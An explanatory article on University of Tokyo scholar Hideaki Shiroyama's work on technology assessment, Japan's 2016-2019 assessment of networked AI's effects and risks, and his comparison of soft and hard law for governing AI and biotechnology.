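# Hideaki Shiroyama on technology governance and AI policy in Japan

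## Shiroyama's work on technology and risk before AI

Hideaki Shiroyama is a professor of public administration at the University of Tokyo who studies science and technology policy, international administration and how governments make policy. According to the profile *SHIROYAMA Hideaki* from the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), he became a full professor in 2006, directed the university's Policy Alternatives Research Institute from 2010 to 2014 and was dean of its Graduate School of Public Policy from 2014 to 2016. The university's Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI), a policy research institute, published much of his later work on new technologies. RIETI lists him as IFI's deputy director from 2019 to March 2021, while the University of Tokyo's page *Shiroyama Hideaki*, for a project dated 2023 to 2025, still lists him as vice director. RIETI's dates fit IFI's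 own records better. IFI's steering committee minutes (2021) name Shiroyama as chair on 14 April 2021, which suggests that he had become director by then, and its notice *Change of the Director / Reorganisation of Research Divisions* names Kensuke Fukushi as the new director from 1 April 2023. Shiroyama has also sat on government councils on nuclear safety, consumer safety, space and AI. The World Economic Forum's profile *Hideaki Shiroyama* also lists him as a councillor of Japan's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which is relevant to his work on nuclear risk.

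Governments can steer a technology with soft law, which consists of non-binding principles, guidelines and standards, or with hard law, which consists of binding statutes, regulations and treaties. To choose between them, a government needs some idea of how the technology will affect the society that adopts it. Much of Shiroyama's work before AI was about how to anticipate those effects.

### Technology assessment and risk

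Shiroyama, in *テクノロジーアセスメント及びリスクアセスメントの枠組みと体制* ("Frameworks and Arrangements for Technology Assessment and Risk Assessment"), a set of slides from 2016, defines technology assessment as broad work from an independent and impartial position. Assessors identify and analyse a technology's effects on society, benefits included, and pass the results to citizens, politicians and officials to support debate and policy decisions. He wrote the slides as groundwork for the communications ministry's assessment of AI, though most of the cases in them are older: cars, coal, animal experiments, nuclear power. Technology assessment, on his account, has six functions:

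1. to sort what people know about a technology and its social effects from what they do not know;
2. to make clear the social and policy problems it will raise, which is an "upstream" job of setting the agenda;
3. to make visible the different perceptions and values that people bring to it;
4. to help interested parties understand one another, work together and exchange knowledge;
5. to support innovation and the design of new institutions, a "downstream" job;
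6. to deepen communication with the wider public.

Risk assessment covers less ground. It deals only with harm to safety or security, and its basic measure is a product:

risk = probability of the damage × size of the damage

Applying the formula requires data, for instance from epidemiology or animal experiments, and choices that data cannot settle. Analysts must decide whether to count only deaths or also injuries and illness, and whether the collapse of a whole large system differs from other disasters in kind or only in size. Where data are lacking, as with low doses of radiation, they estimate or add a safety factor. Some harms also go unnoticed for a long time. Shiroyama's example is freons, refrigerants that were in use for decades before scientists recognised that they damage the ozone layer.

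Risk management begins after the risk has been estimated. Someone must decide how much risk to accept, and an estimate of harm is not enough to decide that. Societies accept cars, for example, despite the deaths they cause, because of the benefits they offer. The decision therefore also requires an assessment of benefits and, Shiroyama adds, of who receives them. If a technology's benefits far exceed its harms but go to a small group while everyone else bears the risk, most people are worse off even though the total is positive. A society may well refuse such a technology, and an assessor who reports only the total will not anticipate the refusal. Shiroyama names the effect of AI and robots on employment as a case to examine in this way.

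The balance of a technology's risks and benefits also shifts when a society changes its aims, even if the technology itself hardly changes. Nuclear power offers a country "cheap" energy but carries a safety risk. Internationally, it provides energy security but raises the risk that nuclear weapons will spread. Once climate change became a public concern, nuclear power gained another benefit because it emits no carbon dioxide in operation, while the emissions of coal-fired power became a serious drawback. When oil prices later rose, people noticed that coal is a fairly secure supply because it comes from many parts of the world.

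Shiroyama writes that human rights and human dignity can work as a "trump card", which is not weighed against benefits. In his example of animal experiments, a utilitarian, who judges acts by the suffering and well-being they produce, will ask researchers to minimize the animals' pain but will not ask for a ban on experiments that science needs. Someone who gives animals rights as weighty as human rights will reject the experiments whatever their benefits. Better measurement of the benefits cannot settle this dispute, because one side does not accept benefits as a justification. Shiroyama expects similar disputes over the moral status of robots and over technologies that enhance human abilities.

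Shiroyama also warns that strict safety rules can prevent the research needed to assess risk. Japanese rules have at times been so strict that licence applicants could not produce the required data in Japan and used results from experiments abroad. He therefore counts the production of knowledge as a benefit in itself and wants laws that leave room for experiments.

### The attempt to establish technology assessment in Japan

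In a one-page essay, *社会課題と技術を繋ぐ仕組みと人材* ("Mechanisms and People to Connect Social Problems and Technology"), Shiroyama (2010) complained that Japan lacked such mechanisms. He wrote that advisory councils on advanced medicine did not hold discussions across ministries, and that the government had planned how to meet its climate targets without a general idea of the society it was aiming for. Engineers and administrators also talked to each other too little. He proposed two remedies, technology assessment and training people who can move between fields. Moving between fields requires different skills from long academic research or the short-term, piecemeal work of a ministry.

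He was by then leading a project with this purpose. It ran from October 2007 to March 2011 with public research funding. Tatsujiro Suzuki led it until January 2010, when he joined Japan's Atomic Energy Commission and Shiroyama took over. In the project's final report, *先進技術の社会影響評価（テクノロジーアセスメント）手法の開発と社会への定着* ("Developing Methods of Technology Assessment for Advanced Technologies and Establishing Them in Society"), Shiroyama says the project aimed to learn why technology assessment had never become established in Japan, to build and test a new method, and to propose a way of making it an institution.

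On the first question, the team interviewed people who had taken part in technology assessment at the Science and Technology Agency and elsewhere in the 1970s. Ministries had tried it, but their routines gave them no reason to continue, and they had no channel for getting the results into policy. Those involved had also expected the results only to affect particular decisions directly, and overlooked how they could gradually change which problems officials notice. The Diet, Japan's parliament, was mainly interested in evaluating individual projects.

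For practice, the team assessed nanotechnology in three fields. After 19 interviews, the medical group concluded that "nanotechnology in medicine" was too broad a topic, so it settled on particles that deliver drugs to a target in the body, for example in cancer treatment. It found almost no published data on their safety or effectiveness. Researchers, regulators, doctors and companies also had little contact with one another, so the group ran three round tables of six people each, and the participants had to write the conclusions themselves and agree on them. The food group planned to study labelling but widened its topic after foreign advisers criticised the plan. At its workshop in September 2009, some participants could not see the point of nanotechnology in food, and neither the food technologists nor the consumer specialists had a settled definition of it. The energy group asked citizens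 what they would want from a home in 2030. It learned that people cannot say much about housing in general, so it moved the discussion to the city of Kashiwa. It published a report on materials that regulate indoor humidity.

The team also carried out quick assessments of topical subjects and published those on carbon nanotubes and synthetic biology. A third, on the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, was never published. It began as a training exercise for a student, with six interviews, and the team did not decide to publish it until the public campaign for the vaccine gathered pace in October 2009. An expert reviewer then refused approval, on the grounds that the text added little to what a weekly magazine would report and listed possibilities without indicating how scientifically likely each was. The second point is a serious objection to technology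 assessment in general, because the method aims to cover effects broadly and readers still need to know which of them to take seriously. Shiroyama's report also acknowledges that nobody applied when the team invited graduate students and researchers in science and engineering to propose topics in spring 2010.

The team ended with five options for a permanent home:

- a support unit for a science and innovation committee in the Diet's lower house, on the model of the former Office of Technology Assessment of the US Congress;
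- an independent unit under a planned government headquarters for science and innovation strategy;
- a unit at the Science Council of Japan;
- a fixed share of public research money for assessments by universities, institutes and non-profits;
- a function inside national research institutes.

The work did not lead to a dedicated technology assessment agency. The team had thought one unlikely within three and a half years, and pursued what it called third-generation assessment. The first generation relied on experts and the second on citizens' participation, while the third spreads small assessments across a network of existing institutions. The team chose the label partly for tactical reasons, because some people in Japan regarded technology assessment as an old idea that had failed. Shiroyama judged the results satisfactory, citing a place for technology assessment in the government's Fourth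 Science and Technology Basic Plan, support from politicians of several parties, and a small continuing project at the University of Tokyo. He conceded that nanotechnology, apart from its use in food, had not been the best choice of subject, and said the largest obstacles to anything permanent were securing stable funding and independence.

Thirteen years later, Japan still lacked the institution. Nakayama (2024), in *先端科学技術政策におけるテクノロジー・アセスメントの法制度設計に関する一考察* ("A Study of the Legal Design of Technology Assessment in Advanced Science and Technology Policy"), argues that Japan should therefore give technology assessment a basis in law. A separate statute for each new technology takes years, and the harm may be irreversible by then. A general duty to assess would give regulators information about risks and unknowns while they decide whether a specific law is needed. Nakayama would model the duty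 on environmental impact assessment, which Japanese law already requires for large projects, but would not limit the duty by size or field.

Nakayama's proposal is weakest in its choice of assessor. It assigns the work to the developers, who profit from the technology and hold most of the data, whereas Shiroyama's definition begins with independence. Nakayama proposes penalties for intentional or grossly negligent failings and review by an outside body, the National Institute of Technology and Evaluation. The proposal would then depend on that reviewer and on whether it could obtain data that a developer would prefer to keep. Nakayama lists the limits of what developers will do voluntarily among the reasons technology assessment stalled in Japan. A legal duty would address that problem but leave the conflict of interest in place.

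### Fukushima and the uncertainty that did not travel

The project's calendar ends with two Japanese–Dutch meetings in Tokyo on 11 March 2011, the day an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the defences of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Three reactors melted down. Shiroyama wrote several papers on nuclear regulation afterwards, and in the 2016 slides he uses the accident to show how knowledge can fail to pass between groups of experts.

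In February 2002 a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers issued a method for estimating tsunami heights at nuclear plants. Engineers were to take the largest past tsunami they could confirm, mostly from written records, and vary the parameters slightly. This yields a definite height to build for, but the historical record limits its accuracy.

Tsunami research was advancing fast at the time. Later in 2002 the government's Earthquake Research Committee, made up mainly of natural scientists, pointed out that earthquakes beyond those on record could strike along the plate boundary offshore. Other researchers studied the sediments left by the Jōgan earthquake of 869, and new simulations produced higher wave estimates for the Fukushima coast. As the specialists learned more, they became less certain, and they began to stress how poorly anyone could predict a tsunami and how little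 protection seawalls could guarantee. Shiroyama writes that this sense of uncertainty did not reach the nuclear safety community.

He lists three kinds of uncertainty here, and the usual meanings of the terms fit the case well. With *statistical uncertainty*, experts know the range of outcomes and can attach probabilities to them, as with small variations around a known past tsunami. With *scenario uncertainty*, they can describe what might happen, such as an earthquake larger than any on record, but cannot say with confidence how likely it is. With *recognised ignorance*, they know that they do not understand the process well enough to list the outcomes. A method built for statistical uncertainty cannot account for the other two kinds.

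Shiroyama connects this to planning for severe accidents. Planners have to decide whether to consider only failures that begin inside a plant or also external events, and whether to reason from probabilities, as engineers do, or from scenarios, as security planners do. An engineer who cannot assign a probability to a giant wave may leave it out of the calculation, while a security planner would ask what happens if it comes. This persuasively explains why an outdated estimate could remain in use. It is less clear whether better communication would have changed the plant, because someone would still have had to make the risk-management decision of how much of this newly uncertain danger to accept and how much to spend on reducing it.

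### Transition management and complex risks

Even a good assessment does not bring a new technology into use or remove the one it replaces, so Shiroyama turns to transition management, the deliberate steering of a change in which a new technology and its institutions displace old ones. He uses a three-level model that Frank Geels published in 2002. The middle level is the *regime*, meaning the existing technology and the markets, user preferences, industry, policy, science and culture that developed around it. These parts fit together, which makes the regime hard to change. The lower level consists of *niches*, where small networks of people try something new, learn from it and link up. The upper level is the *landscape*, the broad background conditions that put pressure on the regime. When this pressure opens a gap, an arrangement from a niche can enter the regime, the other parts adjust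 to it, and a new regime forms.

Rules are among the things that have to change in a transition. In the 2010 essay, Shiroyama had mentioned small personal vehicles and household robots for an ageing population, both of which needed decisions on safety and traffic regulation as well as working machines. Technology assessment can help a transition by showing what society would gain, which adds demand to the push from engineers. Outsiders and informal meetings also help, because they bring in needs and risks that people inside the regime do not see. He notes that a transition may pass its tipping point without an explicit decision by society, in which case any later assessment can only describe the result. Shiroyama thinks uncertainty sometimes makes a decision possible, presumably because people agree more easily before they know who will lose.

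Fukushima was also a compound event, in which a natural disaster set off a technological one, and the slides compare such cases with the way information technology can multiply effects across systems. In his later work, Shiroyama studied risks that cross fields and borders as a subject in itself. The entry for *Global Governance of the New Information Technology and Biotechnology* in KAKEN, Japan's database of public research grants, lists a 2020 essay in the journal *Shisō* on global risk governance and its limits, and a 2022 seminar on complex risks at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. UTokyo Cam, the site of the Tokyo–Cambridge partnership, summarises a seminar on the same subject in which Shiroyama named communication between disciplines and with stakeholders as the main challenges, drawing on nuclear regulation, COVID-19, AI and biotechnology. Under the grant, worth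 about 34 million yen from 2018 to 2022, he moved from nuclear power and genetically modified food to AI and genome editing, where, according to the KAKEN entry, the technology moves faster, more private actors take part and the range of risks is wider.

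## Assessing AI's effects and risks for the Japanese government, 2016 to 2019

Japan hosted the G7's information and communications ministers in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, proposed that the G7 countries, with help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lead an international discussion of non-binding principles for developing AI and guidelines to explain them. She handed out eight draft principles that a study group at her ministry had published two weeks earlier: transparency, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics, support for users and accountability. The other countries agreed to the proposal, according to the ministry's slides of January 2017.

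In October 2016 the ministry turned the study group into a larger body, the Conference toward AI Network Society. Its name comes from "AI networking", the ministry's term for AI systems being connected to networks and to one another. The conference had one subcommittee to draft the principles and another to assess AI's effects. Shiroyama chaired the impact assessment subcommittee and was also a member of the drafting subcommittee.

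### From Takamatsu to the OECD and the G20

The conference considered adding a ninth principle, collaboration, to stress the benefits of linking AI systems smoothly. It also looked for ways to give the non-binding principles practical force. The January slides suggest three: governments could include the principles in their purchasing conditions, developers could seek voluntary third-party certification, and users of a conforming system could face less legal liability if it caused an accident. The last option would have needed binding law to support the principles.

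In March 2017 the ministry held an international symposium at the University of Tokyo, with officials from the United States, Germany, France, Italy, the EU and the OECD. According to the host's own account, in the conference's draft report for 2017, participants broadly agreed that a non-regulatory, non-binding approach suited AI. Opinion elsewhere was less settled. The same draft notes that the European Parliament had voted a month earlier to ask the European Commission for binding rules on robots, including a register of "smart robots" and rules on liability for harm.

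OECD members adopted a set of AI principles in May 2019. Japan held the G20 presidency that year, and in June the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text. Both sets are non-binding, as Takaichi had proposed. The OECD's five principles for trustworthy AI cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Much of the Japanese draft has a counterpart in these five, but controllability and collaboration are not separate principles.

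Japan can fairly claim to have started the discussion among governments. It is harder to say how much of the wording it supplied, because many others were writing principles at the same time. By early 2017, the White House had published a report on AI, the engineers' association IEEE had issued a first draft on ethical design, and a meeting at Asilomar in California had produced 23 principles.

### How the subcommittee assessed AI

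The subcommittee had 34 members, counting Shiroyama and the deputy chair, the legal scholar Takehiro Ohya. They included lawyers, economists and philosophers, a representative of older computer users, and managers from Google, IBM, Microsoft, NEC and Fujitsu's research arm. The panel was less independent than Shiroyama asks assessors to be, because a ministry that was promoting AI guidelines ran it and several members worked for companies that sold AI.

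The ministry's secretariat set out the plan in a December 2016 paper, so the design was not Shiroyama's alone. A preliminary assessment, due by summer 2017, would inform the draft guidelines that Japan wanted to offer for international discussion, and a longer, field-by-field assessment would follow. Shiroyama presented the method in March 2017 in *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響・リスクの評価* ("Assessing the Effects and Risks of AI Networking"), a set of slides that combines the subcommittee's framework with a few pages of personal observations.

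The preliminary assessment covered ten use cases: disaster response, vehicles, health, education and training, retail and logistics, manufacturing and maintenance, agriculture, lending, public services and infrastructure, and daily life. The subcommittee adapted them from existing collections, including Stanford University's AI100 study and the work of a Cabinet Office panel. It examined each case at two stages. Before linkage, an AI system works alone over the internet and helps its user. After linkage, AI systems exchange information and coordinate. The subcommittee expected linkage to increase the benefits greatly and change the risks.

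For each stage the members listed benefits, meaning things that people could not do before or could now do faster or more accurately. They then listed risks, and a risk counted if it met any of these conditions:

- it was new and arose from the use of AI;
- it existed already but was greater with AI than without it;
- it was smaller with AI than without it, but an accident could still do fairly large or widespread damage.

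The last condition applies even when AI lowers the expected number of deaths. Suppose that separate accidents kill 100 people a year, one at a time, and that linked AI systems replace them with a one-in-ten yearly chance of a failure that kills 500. The expected toll, the usual measure of risk, falls from 100 deaths a year to 50, and an assessor who compared only the totals would record a benefit. Under the subcommittee's rule, the possible disaster stays on the list so that someone can ask whether society is prepared for it.

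### The disaster response case

In the version set before AI systems are linked, an AI system reads the location and vital signs sent by a victim's phone or wearable device, and calls for rescue if the person's condition worsens. Drones with cameras search for people rescuers cannot easily see from the air. In the shelters, AI gives evacuees recovery information and health advice, which might help contain an epidemic. The subcommittee expected earlier rescues and healthier evacuees.

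Each use has its own risks. The system may misjudge someone's condition and fail to call for a rescue they need. A drone may stop working because the network is slow or cut off, or because someone has hacked it. The health adviser may lack an important fact about an evacuee and give advice that makes them ill.

After linkage, the AI systems combine reports on victims, damage forecasts and stocks of supplies. They simulate supply and demand as conditions change, and propose how to divide rescue teams, route ambulances and lorries, and share goods among shelters. If people have delegated the decision to them, they carry out the plan at once. The subcommittee named three dangers here:

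- people who do not use AI may drop out of the rescue plan or be served unfairly late;
- some systems may each pursue the best result for their own users and demand too much, so that the overall plan fails;
- faulty links or wrong decisions may destroy trust in the systems.

An engineer who tested one product at a time would probably miss the first two. A rescue app can work perfectly for everyone who has it and still cause a neighbour without a phone to be rescued last. This case, which comes from the scenario method, is a concrete answer to the distributive question Shiroyama had raised in 2016.

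The proposed safeguards are less developed. The subcommittee suggested limiting acceptable prediction errors, defining which decisions AI may take and under what conditions, and standardising the interfaces between systems. It also wanted regular dialogue among those concerned in ordinary times and a separate arrangement for communication in an emergency. Common interfaces should reduce faulty links, but they do not stop a system from requesting more than its share, and none of the safeguards directly protects people without a phone. "Optimal" is also undefined. A plan that saves the most lives may differ from one that reaches the most badly injured first, and someone has to choose between these goals before a system can optimise for either.

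### Loss of control and the missing probabilities

The subcommittee identified three risks of the linked stage that it thought were common to all ten cases, so it left them out of the individual cases. The *security* risk was that hackers could disable AI systems. The *opacity* risk was that a fault of unknown origin could disable systems linked in many complicated layers. The *loss of control* risk was that an attack or malfunction could make AI systems hard to control and bring down all the linked systems.

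The subcommittee used "loss of control" to mean something closer to a power cut spreading across a grid than to an AI that pursues its own aims and resists correction, which is the meaning readers of more recent work on AI safety may expect.

Leaving these risks out was a mistake, although it avoided repeating the same lines ten times, because the same cause does different damage in different uses. If linked lending systems fail, customers wait for their loans, but if linked systems fail during an earthquake, people could be left under rubble. The omission also made the assessment less useful for its stated purpose. When the conference ordered the draft principles, it grouped transparency and controllability together as the ones meant to curb risks peculiar to AI. The use cases do not examine the matching risks, opacity and loss of control, after systems are linked.

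The assessment also did not estimate how likely or how large any harm would be. Its "risk assessment" column listed only the kinds of evaluation that someone should make, such as of the effect on users' lives and health. The December plan had called only for "scenario analysis" of risks, so the omission was by design. It was a defensible choice in 2017, when nobody had data on linked AI systems in a disaster. By Shiroyama's own formula, however, the result was a list of questions for a later risk assessment rather than a risk assessment itself, and a government could not use it to decide whether to spend first on back-up networks or on finding people without phones.

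Members saw other gaps, according to the minutes of February 2017. Arisa Ema, a researcher on technology and society, asked what period the scenarios were meant to describe. Tatsuya Kurosaka pointed out that for a time some districts would be well connected and others barely connected, and that this transitional period would have its own problems. Tomoaki Watanabe noticed that the risks of *not* using AI were missing. The economist Isamu Yamamoto wanted each case to cover jobs and the assessment to consider inequality across society. A banker objected to the lending case, in which banks varied loans according to a customer's health, and said that no bank would refuse someone for being ill.

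In the cases, the goal was fixed and an AI helped people reach it. The sociologist Shinichiro Inaba raised the most fundamental questions, asking when such support becomes a joint decision and when the AI takes the lead.

Three weeks later, Shiroyama's slides reflected some of the criticism. They included income redistribution in the plan for the field-by-field assessment, as Yamamoto had asked, and listed the mixture of AI users and non-users as a matter for attention, but the scenarios still had no dates. The longer field-by-field assessment was to replace the earlier study group's sixteen fields, ten of them industrial, with twelve based on the user's life, such as health, work and housing. It was also to focus on cases that span fields, for example health and personal finances.

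In May 2017 the legal scholar Shuya Hayashi raised the danger of digital cartels, in which competing firms share an algorithm and their prices move together. Most of the risks in the linked disaster, health and manufacturing cases come from systems going wrong, but a digital cartel harms customers even when the systems work smoothly. Watanabe proposed a fund to compensate accident victims when a small developer is responsible and cannot afford to pay them.

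### Shiroyama's view of the exercise

Shiroyama raises some of the same doubts in his own pages of the March slides. One is about *framing*, the choice of which technical system and which effects to examine. Parliamentary technology assessors in Europe had framed the subject as the future of labour, and their British counterparts as automation and the workforce, while the White House had looked at the future of AI in general. The choice matters because an assessor who starts from labour will find effects on labour. Shiroyama had already asked in the 2016 slides whether "AI networking" was the right frame for Japan or whether "intelligent" information technology would be better. The ministry kept AI networking, which helps explain why the subcommittee was good at finding problems between systems.

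Shiroyama also warned against assessing AI as if today's industries would stay the same. He wanted several scenarios for how the technology might develop and how society might change, including different views of what kind of society to aim for. The subcommittee used a single path of development, from separate systems to linked ones. Its scenarios differed much more in the field where AI was used than in how the future might turn out.

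He treated jobs as a test case for distinguishing effects from risks, which is difficult because automation that reduces employment also increases efficiency. For example, the subcommittee's manufacturing case lists the fall in necessary employment under effects, where the other entries are benefits, and does not mention it among the risks.

His third point was that assessors should keep a "moderate distance" from policymakers, with some freedom to look beyond one ministry's jurisdiction. The communications ministry did not run hospitals or banks, so its panel could examine both without defending the ministry's own rules. But Shiroyama saw that this distance also had a drawback. Only the preliminary assessment had a the kind of route into policy that the assessments of the 1970s lacked, through the guidelines for the OECD. He could only ask where else the field-by-field results should go.

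Shiroyama (2018), in *AI and Technology Assessment Framework, Institutions and Experimental Attempts*, compared the exercise with assessments by other bodies and found it unusually comprehensive and more distant from the research and use of AI. He drew two issues from it. The first was the relationship between developers and the users who supply the data from which a system learns, since both shape what the system does. The second was the transition period in which users and non-users live side by side. The exercise was not independent of the ministry, which had a policy to promote and chose the timetable to suit it.

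### Delegating decisions to people and machines

Inaba's question about who leads a decision became a main theme of Shiroyama's work in 2018. By then the government had adopted "Society 5.0", its vision of a society that closely links digital systems to the physical world. In slides for an education ministry advisory council, *「Society 5.0」と人文学・社会科学の役割* ("'Society 5.0' and the Role of the Humanities and Social Sciences"), Shiroyama insisted that using technology is not an end in itself and that people must discuss what kind of society they want.

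He doubted that delegating decisions to AI was as new as it seemed, because organisations have always delegated decisions to people, who also do unexpected things. When considering the criticism that AI is a black box, he asked how far anyone can rely on the explanations that people, including judges, give for their own decisions. He responded to the worry that AI weakens personal autonomy by asking how the media and advertising had already been affecting it. *Lecture Report* (Maeda and Mizukami, 2018) summarises a University of Tokyo round table that year at which he suggested that AI might take over certain routine decisions, although many factors enter into human judgment.

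Politics is harder because it has to deal with many people's conflicting values and interests. Shiroyama asked whether political decisions should stay with humans, but left the question open. He noted that deliberation is tiring and not always desirable, and that it is not obvious whether a person or a machine would be calmer about using a weapon.

Researchers are developing algorithms to correct bias, but Shiroyama noted that officials sometimes use their discretion to favour a minority deliberately, so that its needs become visible. A system built only to treat everyone alike would remove that advantage. To cope with harmful bias, he recommended asking where a document came from, as historians do, and keeping more than one channel of information, as some organisations do.

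Shiroyama thought AI divides responsibility in a distinctive way. One party develops the system, another trains it with data, and someone else uses it. Each can blame the others, and perhaps nobody ends up responsible. Corporate liability and insurance are ways to compensate victims without finding a guilty individual. He also suggested learning from accident investigation, where the aim is to solve the problem together.

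The comparison with human delegates is useful because it shows that people can be opaque too, but it leaves out scale. A faulty AI system can make the same mistake everywhere at once, while a careless official's mistakes are limited to one office. The subcommittee addressed this by deciding to count risks that AI reduces overall but that could still do wide damage, and including that rule would strengthen the argument about delegation. KAKEN lists two short essays from 2019 in which Shiroyama returned to the subject for readers in public administration. One is on the division of roles between people and machines, and the other is on the prospects and problems of using AI and robots in government.

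## A framework for governing AI and biotechnology, 2018 to 2023

The project in which Shiroyama compared AI with new biotechnology ended in March 2022, according to KAKEN, but the team held its closing workshop and published its main papers a year later. One group studied AI, another studied biotechnology, and a third, which included specialists in nuclear power and space, looked for what the cases had in common. According to the project's final report, the team wanted to know how the technologies were changing, what kinds of risk they carried, and how governments could divide the work of governing them with companies and other private bodies.

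Japan Up Close's *The Challenge of Guiding Technology in the 21st Century* (2020), an article on the workshop the University of Tokyo held that February, explains why the organisers paired AI with biotechnology. Both had ranked high in a 2017 World Economic Forum survey for potential benefits and for lasting harm to society. Private companies had done much of the development in both fields, and many people feared that the creators of either technology could lose control of it.

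Each part of the project ended in a working paper. Arisa Ema, who had questioned the ministry's scenarios in 2017, wrote on AI. Makiko Matsuo wrote on biotechnology and argued that Japan needs an arrangement for coordinating policy across the whole field. Yee-Kuang Heng compared how Britain and Singapore train policymakers to think about the future. Shiroyama (2023), in *新興技術ガバナンスの構造* ("The Structure of Emerging Technology Governance"), drew the general comparison. He starts from five problems:

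1. *Speed.* A technology may develop faster than anyone can write rules for it, which scholars call the "pacing problem".
2. *Spreading uses.* Biotechnology moved from food and medicine into energy. AI is a general-purpose technology and enters many fields at the same time.
3. *Widening concerns.* People first worried about safety, and now also about the environment, human rights, fairness, security and the climate.
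4. *Moving from principles to practice.* Many bodies have written principles for AI. Carrying them out requires knowledge of the setting in which people use it.
5. *Merging technologies.* AI speeds up biological research, which helps people who develop medicines and could also help people who develop biological weapons.

Shiroyama offers a response to each of the first four. He treats the merging of technologies mainly as a reason speed matters more, although the weapons example seems to need its own response.

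### Foresight, soft law and the Collingridge dilemma

To keep up with a fast-moving technology, governments can start earlier by using foresight (the systematic study of possible futures) and horizon scanning (a continuing search for early signs of new technologies and their consequences). Shiroyama counts the communications ministry's assessment of AI networking as an example of such work.

He also thinks foresight has a limit, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can change it fairly easily but does not know enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users depend on the technology, and control comes too late to make much difference. The harm from freons, Shiroyama's earlier example, went unnoticed for decades.

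Better forecasts cannot remove the dilemma, because some effects appear only when a technology is in use. Shiroyama therefore emphasizes detecting problems as early as possible and having a mechanism to adjust how people use the technology in response. That requires rules that are easy to change, so he sees a case for soft law, such as guidelines that officials and companies can agree on quickly and revise as they learn more.

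Japan's institutions make such feedback difficult. In *Governance issues for the Reconstruction of the Science and Technology Policy System*, Matsuo and Shiroyama (2022) point out that different bodies in Japan handle basic research, applied research and the introduction of a technology into society. Results do not pass smoothly from one body to the next, and lessons from use do not return to the researchers. Matsuo and Shiroyama want to combine horizon scanning, foresight, technology assessment and risk management into one process, ending with a review that informs the next round.

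Matsuo and Shiroyama use Japan's treatment of genome-edited food, made from organisms whose DNA scientists have altered at a chosen place, as an example of a rule that gathers information. Japan exempts some of these products from its rules on genetic modification, on the grounds that they pose no more risk than conventional breeding. Developers still consult officials beforehand and notify them of each product, so officials can follow products that the stricter rules do not cover. The information is also open to the public. Matsuo and Shiroyama also note that agility may conflict with stability, which is a problem for a company that has to plan a ten-year investment when the guideline may change within two years.

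### What happened at iGEM

Shiroyama's most detailed example of adaptive rules comes from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer organisms. In 2016 a team from the University of Minnesota worked on a gene drive, a genetic change that biases inheritance so that it can spread through a population. Scientists hope to use gene drives against mosquitoes that carry disease, but a drive released into the wild could cross borders and affect later generations. iGEM, which had no policy on gene drives at the time, published one in February 2017 and revised it in May 2019.

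Shiroyama writes that iGEM's safety committee responded to a proposal from the Minnesota team, but the committee's warning came after the proposal stage. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, two of whom work on safety at iGEM, report in *iGEM and Gene Drives* (2022) that the committee learned about the gene drive only when the students arrived to present their finished project. They call this a near miss. The students had tried to build one drive that turned yeast red and another that reversed the change. They got some components to work but did not produce a functional drive.

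The committee had discussed gene drives in September 2015 and assumed it had several years to write a policy. The student project came only 11 months after a key publication on gene drives in yeast. An outside safety professional read the team's form and did not flag it, because the students were not using pathogens or other materials that iGEM treated as especially risky. Their university's biosafety office did not know about the gene drive either.

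iGEM missed the experiment even though horizon scanning had already identified gene drives. Because earlier discussions had familiarized the committee with the issues and the experts, it was able to draft a policy during the competition's final event. Early detection, in Shiroyama's sense, has to include finding out when somebody starts to use a technology, which a general watch on the scientific literature will not reveal. iGEM now requires teams to declare any plan to use a gene drive and checks their project descriptions and websites for undeclared ones.

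The 2019 revision is better evidence for feedback. Under the 2017 policy, three teams in each of the next two years declared gene drive projects that turned out not to involve gene drives, so iGEM clarified its definition. Millett and colleagues report that no team had carried out gene drive research in the competition since 2016, but they concede that the policy itself may have discouraged students. It is therefore unclear how well the rules would work for a real gene drive project.

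iGEM also has a power that most authors of soft law lack. It can disqualify a team that fails to declare a gene drive, whereas a ministry that issues a voluntary guideline cannot remove a company from the market for ignoring it.

### Regulating the product or the technology

Governments have traditionally regulated by field of use, with separate rules for medicines, food and vehicles. Shiroyama calls this vertical regulation. Horizontal regulation covers a technology in every field where people use it. The two approaches can lead to very different rules for the same object, as the history of genetically modified food shows.

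In 1986, the United States decided to regulate genetically modified products by their properties. It reasoned that genetic modification has no special risk of its own, so regulators should judge a modified tomato like any other product, under existing laws. The EU chose to regulate the process of modification, on the premise that it makes a product different in kind and may carry undiscovered risks. The European Commission's research directorate preferred the American approach, but its environment directorate prevailed, and a 1990 directive covered the release of modified organisms regardless of their use.

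International bodies tried to narrow the gap, but it persisted. The OECD published safety considerations in 1986 and proposed in 1993 that assessors judge a new food by its "substantial equivalence" to a familiar one. Codex, the UN's food standards body, adopted general principles in 2003. The EU stopped approving new modified products in 1999, and in 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that genome-edited crops count as genetically modified organisms.

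Shiroyama sees the same division over AI. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a binding law that would apply across fields. The United States issued two non-binding documents, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022 and a risk management framework from the standards institute NIST in January 2023. The history of biotechnology is a reason for caution about the AI principles that the OECD and G20 adopted in 2019, because it shows that governments can agree on principles and still regulate in incompatible ways for decades.

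The parallel is imperfect because the AI Act, although it applies across sectors, places many of its heaviest duties on particular "high-risk" uses, such as hiring. Regulating systems according to their use has something in common with the American approach to genetically modified food.

### Does soft law avoid conflict?

Shiroyama's central argument is that soft law across fields has served as a practical way to avoid excessive conflict between the two kinds of regulation. Fields where safety matters most, such as food, health and transport, already have hard law. If general AI rules were binding too, the maker of a diagnostic system could face a medical law and an AI law with different demands. If the general rules were only a guideline, the medical law would take precedence. Shiroyama is explaining an arrangement that Japan and the United States already had, and he does not claim that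 it suits every country.

The explanation is plausible for a diagnostic system but weaker where no field has a strong law of its own. Shiroyama concedes that soft law is hard to enforce, can be unpredictable and opaque, and may be made through a procedure that lacks legitimacy. These faults matter less when a regulator with legal powers backs the guideline, and much more in the linked systems his subcommittee studied in 2017, where ambulances, shelters and suppliers share a plan and a failure may occur between fields.

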